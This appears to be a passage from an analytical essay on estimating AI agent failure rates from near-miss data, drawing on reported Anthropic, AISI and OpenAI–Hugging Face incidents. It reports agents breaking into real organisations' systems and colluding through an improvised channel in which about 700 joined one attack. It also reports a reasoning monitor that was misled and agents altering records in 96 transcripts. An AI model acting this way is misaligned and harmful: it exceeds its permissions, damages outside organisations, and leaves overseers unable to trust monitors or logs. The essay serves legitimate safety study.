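AISI stresses that the 19 actions were not separate incidents. Most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and agents in later runs found and reused things that an earlier agent had left on the internet. The evidence could count as 19 actions, 10 runs, or little more than one event.

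| | Anthropic's July review | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Runs checked | 141,006 | 122 |
| Internet access | Open by mistake in the affected runs | Open on purpose |
| Developer's filters against cyber misuse | Off in the affected runs | Off |
| What counted | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems | Unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, even if it failed |
| Runs with such an event | 6 | 10 |
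| Rate per run | 0.004% | 8.2% |

The two rates differ by a factor of about 1,900. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since Anthropic's count leaves out failed attempts, while the most serious attempts in AISI's test all failed. The tasks also differ. AISI's runs all posed one hard challenge, and in some of them faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, though some agents misbehaved with correct instructions too. Runs also vary in length. The Anthropic runs that ended in a breach each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, far longer than an agent needs to pay an invoice.

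At a million tasks a day, the purchasing company would have 4 to 62 breaches a day by Anthropic's interval and about 82,000 by AISI's rate. Neither forecast is credible, because the company does not ask its agent to break into anything. Both organisations also tested models without the filters that protect released products. Anthropic later calculated that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three of its main incidents, and the checks on autonomous actions in its programming tool would have blocked two.

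A third safeguard, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, did worse. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated. The agent's error caused the monitor's, so a forecast that multiplied their error rates would have been too low.

Calculating a near-miss ratio requires counts of failed attempts and successful breaches from the same runs. Anthropic published the breaches and AISI published mainly the failed attempts, so dividing one count by the other would mix results from two different experiments.

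### Seven hundred agents in one attack

A third incident shows why even a large count of failures can be weak evidence about their rate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let in outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack.

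Suppose that OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents, which would make the participation rate 3.5%. A repeat of the test might produce no participants, because the attack depended on a few early steps by individual agents. One agent set up the main channel through which the others communicated, and another found a way into Hugging Face. Once the attack had begun, over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the channel for at least four hours joined in. If the agents had acted independently, a repeat would almost certainly produce between 620 and 780 participants.

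The chance that an attack happens therefore depends mostly on the most extreme agents among tens of thousands, much as worst-query risk depends on the most dangerous query. The number of participants depends on how the other agents respond.

Statisticians describe this kind of dependence with a correlation ρ between the outcomes of any two members of a group. A group of n agents is then about as informative as

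n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, the 1,200 agents on the channel are worth about ten. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. Treating the 700 participants as 700 independent events would fix their expected number to within about 8%. If the attack counts as a single event, the 95% interval for the expected number of attacks in such a test runs from 0.03 to 5.6.

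A clean record is also weaker evidence of a low failure rate when failures are clustered. Suppose the purchasing agent handles a million tasks a day and makes one unlawful payment per million tasks on average. If failures were independent, a clean year would be practically impossible. If the payments instead come in batches of 700, a batch arrives about once every 700 days, and the company has a 59% chance of a clean year. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, which assumes independence, gives a 63% chance of a failure on the first day, but the actual chance is about 0.14%. When a batch does arrive, the company will face 700 unlawful payments at once, even if it prepared for only one.

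Besides a communication channel, the agents largely shared a model and its training history. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the joint report, attributes most of the activity to one internal OpenAI model and roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the internal model was trained when agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that some models had received rewards in training after using unintended methods.

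Cutting the channel would not have made the agents independent, because copies of one model tend to respond alike to the same situation. Knight and Leveson found that even separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and copies of one model have far more in common than those programs did.

### Warnings before the breach

The Hugging Face attack is also one of the few AI incidents with a published history of earlier warnings. OpenAI's report dates the main ones:

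- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message channel and that agents had reached the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the same cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a shared internal system. They took that system offline and tightened the controls.

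OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Three warnings passed without a breach of Hugging Face's systems and the fourth episode led to one, so a rough estimate of the chance of a breach per episode is one in four. With so little data, the 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 81%. The choice of episodes is also arbitrary, since OpenAI's report describes several other unauthorised actions between 8 May and 5 July, most of which OpenAI connected to the attack only afterwards. Counting all of them would raise the number of episodes without a breach from three to perhaps eight.

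A precursor analysis of the kind nuclear regulators use would have weighted each episode by how close it came to a breach. The 5 July episode would presumably have counted for much more than the messages in May, because by then less separated the agents from the outside world. But the analyst would also have needed to know how likely agents with that much control were to go on to attack another company, and nobody had measured that.

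### Whether a blocked action is a near miss

If the purchasing agent drafts a payment to a sanctioned firm and the automatic check blocks it, the company could record this as a near miss or as evidence that its safeguard works. Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to different forecasts. If the company installs a better check that also recognises shell companies, it will block more payments, so its near-miss count will rise even as fewer unlawful payments go through. A check that wrongly blocks lawful payments would also raise the count.

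In the AISI test, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer refused it. AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow because it depended on human vigilance and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. A blocked action that faced only one attentive volunteer is more alarming than one that faced three independent filters, even though a log would list both as "blocked".

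One solution is to count every attempt the agent makes at a forbidden action and to record separately which safeguard, if any, stopped it. This separates the agent's behavior from the performance of the safeguards. A better filter would leave the number of attempts unchanged, as long as the developer does not also retrain the agent or let it learn which attempts fail.

It is also unclear how to count an agent that stops on its own. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped the attack. Anthropic's first post presented this as cautiously encouraging. When Anthropic's researchers later restarted the model from various points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most reruns, so they now think the stop may have been luck.

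### Grading incidents by severity

A ratio of minor to major incidents is reliable only if people grade incidents consistently, and grades can change even within one company. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. By September, after further analysis of the same incidents, it described biased reasoning and recklessness in the models and called the Mythos 5 case especially concerning. Anyone counting alignment failures by severity would have had to revise their totals.

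Independent graders also disagree. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each graded ten reported incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is small and the reviewers worked from incomplete reports, but agreement this low is still a poor basis for comparing adjacent grades.

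Small grading errors have a large effect on rare categories. If a year's log contains 1,000 minor incidents and ten severe ones, and reviewers misgrade 2% of the minor incidents as severe, the log will show 980 minor and 30 severe incidents, and the ratio will fall from 100:1 to about 33:1. The same reviewers could produce a different ratio next year even if the agents don't change. Changing the grader has a similar effect. MIT uses a language model to grade incidents and plans to regrade its whole collection with a new model and new instructions, so figures from before and after will not be directly comparable.

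Some data grade AI agent incidents by severity, but they do not yet establish a ratio between the grades. A summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) lists 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour, of which about 25 involved deception and five could have fooled users even on closer review. Five out of 44 is 11%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 25% if the 44 were a random sample of all such incidents. They probably were not, because the most serious grade is defined by how well the agent avoids detection, so reviewers are most likely to miss those incidents.

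Milder incidents did not give Anthropic a usable forecast either. Its earlier safety reports had described less serious forms of the same two faults, such as a model that justified price-fixing in a simulated business. Yet Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave it no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the July incidents. Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of these specific faults, which suggests that graded measures could at least rank models. But Anthropic reported that comparison after the incidents, when it knew which faults to test for.

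### What reaches the record

Most of these incidents were found because someone looked for them. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. By the end of July it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. AISI had no monitor watching the test itself, and found its incident when a general security monitor flagged unusual traffic. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI and a second testing organisation both reported new cases on 4 August. A rise in reported incidents during that summer is therefore partly due to more searching.

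Companies can also choose what to publish. According to *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters made it public. Near misses are easier to keep private than breaches because they have no outside victim who might speak up.

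Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the AIAAIC Repository, have the same gaps. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) puts the three breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July into a single record with an AI-generated summary, so counting records would give one incident, while counting organisations gives three. Nobody reports the runs in which nothing happened, so the databases cannot supply the denominator for a failure rate. Dividing their totals by an estimate of all AI use would repeat the problem of the 481 million transcripts on a larger scale.

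The databases are more useful as a source of test cases, because an incident report can reveal a kind of task missing from the evaluation set. Anthropic has since added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. Other developers can add such a test without having had the incident themselves.

### The case for reporting near misses

MIT's report points to aviation, healthcare and nuclear power, where incident reporting has helped industry and regulators find recurring risks and prevent harm. Developers of AI agents have an advantage over nuclear analysts, who cannot rerun a storm to see how often the generators would have failed. A developer can restart an agent from the moment before a near miss, hundreds of times if necessary, and count how often it goes on to cause harm. This frequency estimates the conditional probability that precursor analysts have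 to calculate from an event tree. Anthropic reran its internal model this way on a small scale.

The accuracy of such estimates is limited by how realistic the simulation is. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about predicting how they would behave with real targets.

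A useful report also states how many tasks gave the agent an opportunity to fail. Suppose 600 of the purchasing company's 30 million monthly tasks involve a sanctioned party. The agent tries to pay in 60 of them, and the check blocks every attempt. The attempts have six causes, such as one misread supplier name that appears on 20 invoices. The attempt rate is 10% of opportunities, with a relative error of about 40% because there are only six independent causes. If the company expands into a market where sanctioned parties are ten times as common, it can expect about 600 attempts a month. The company could not make this forecast from the count of 60 near misses alone, and the forecast assumes that the causes of error are the same in the new market.

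According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to determine which models were involved in an incident, which safeguards were active, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. The last question is close to what a forecaster needs to know. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The cost may limit such investigations to serious cases. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 in computing credits over six days to investigate the Hugging Face incident, for which they had about 1,300 agent transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and report that these agents were often unreliable.

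Mandatory openness could also lead companies to volunteer less. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions but not their main conclusions. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report. By contrast, US law requires nuclear plants to report incidents.

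Near-miss records also go out of date quickly. Mythos 5's rate on the simulated task was about 80%, while its successor's was about 30%, and each new model or safeguard would require a new estimate. Even months of complete near-miss reports from an old agent may be little help in predicting how its replacement will behave.

There may also be too few warnings. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered what the record showed in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, although the alterations they saw were small tests. If later agents get better at altering records, the number of recorded near misses could fall while the risk rises. A company could check for this by planting known violations in its logs and measuring how many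 its monitors find.
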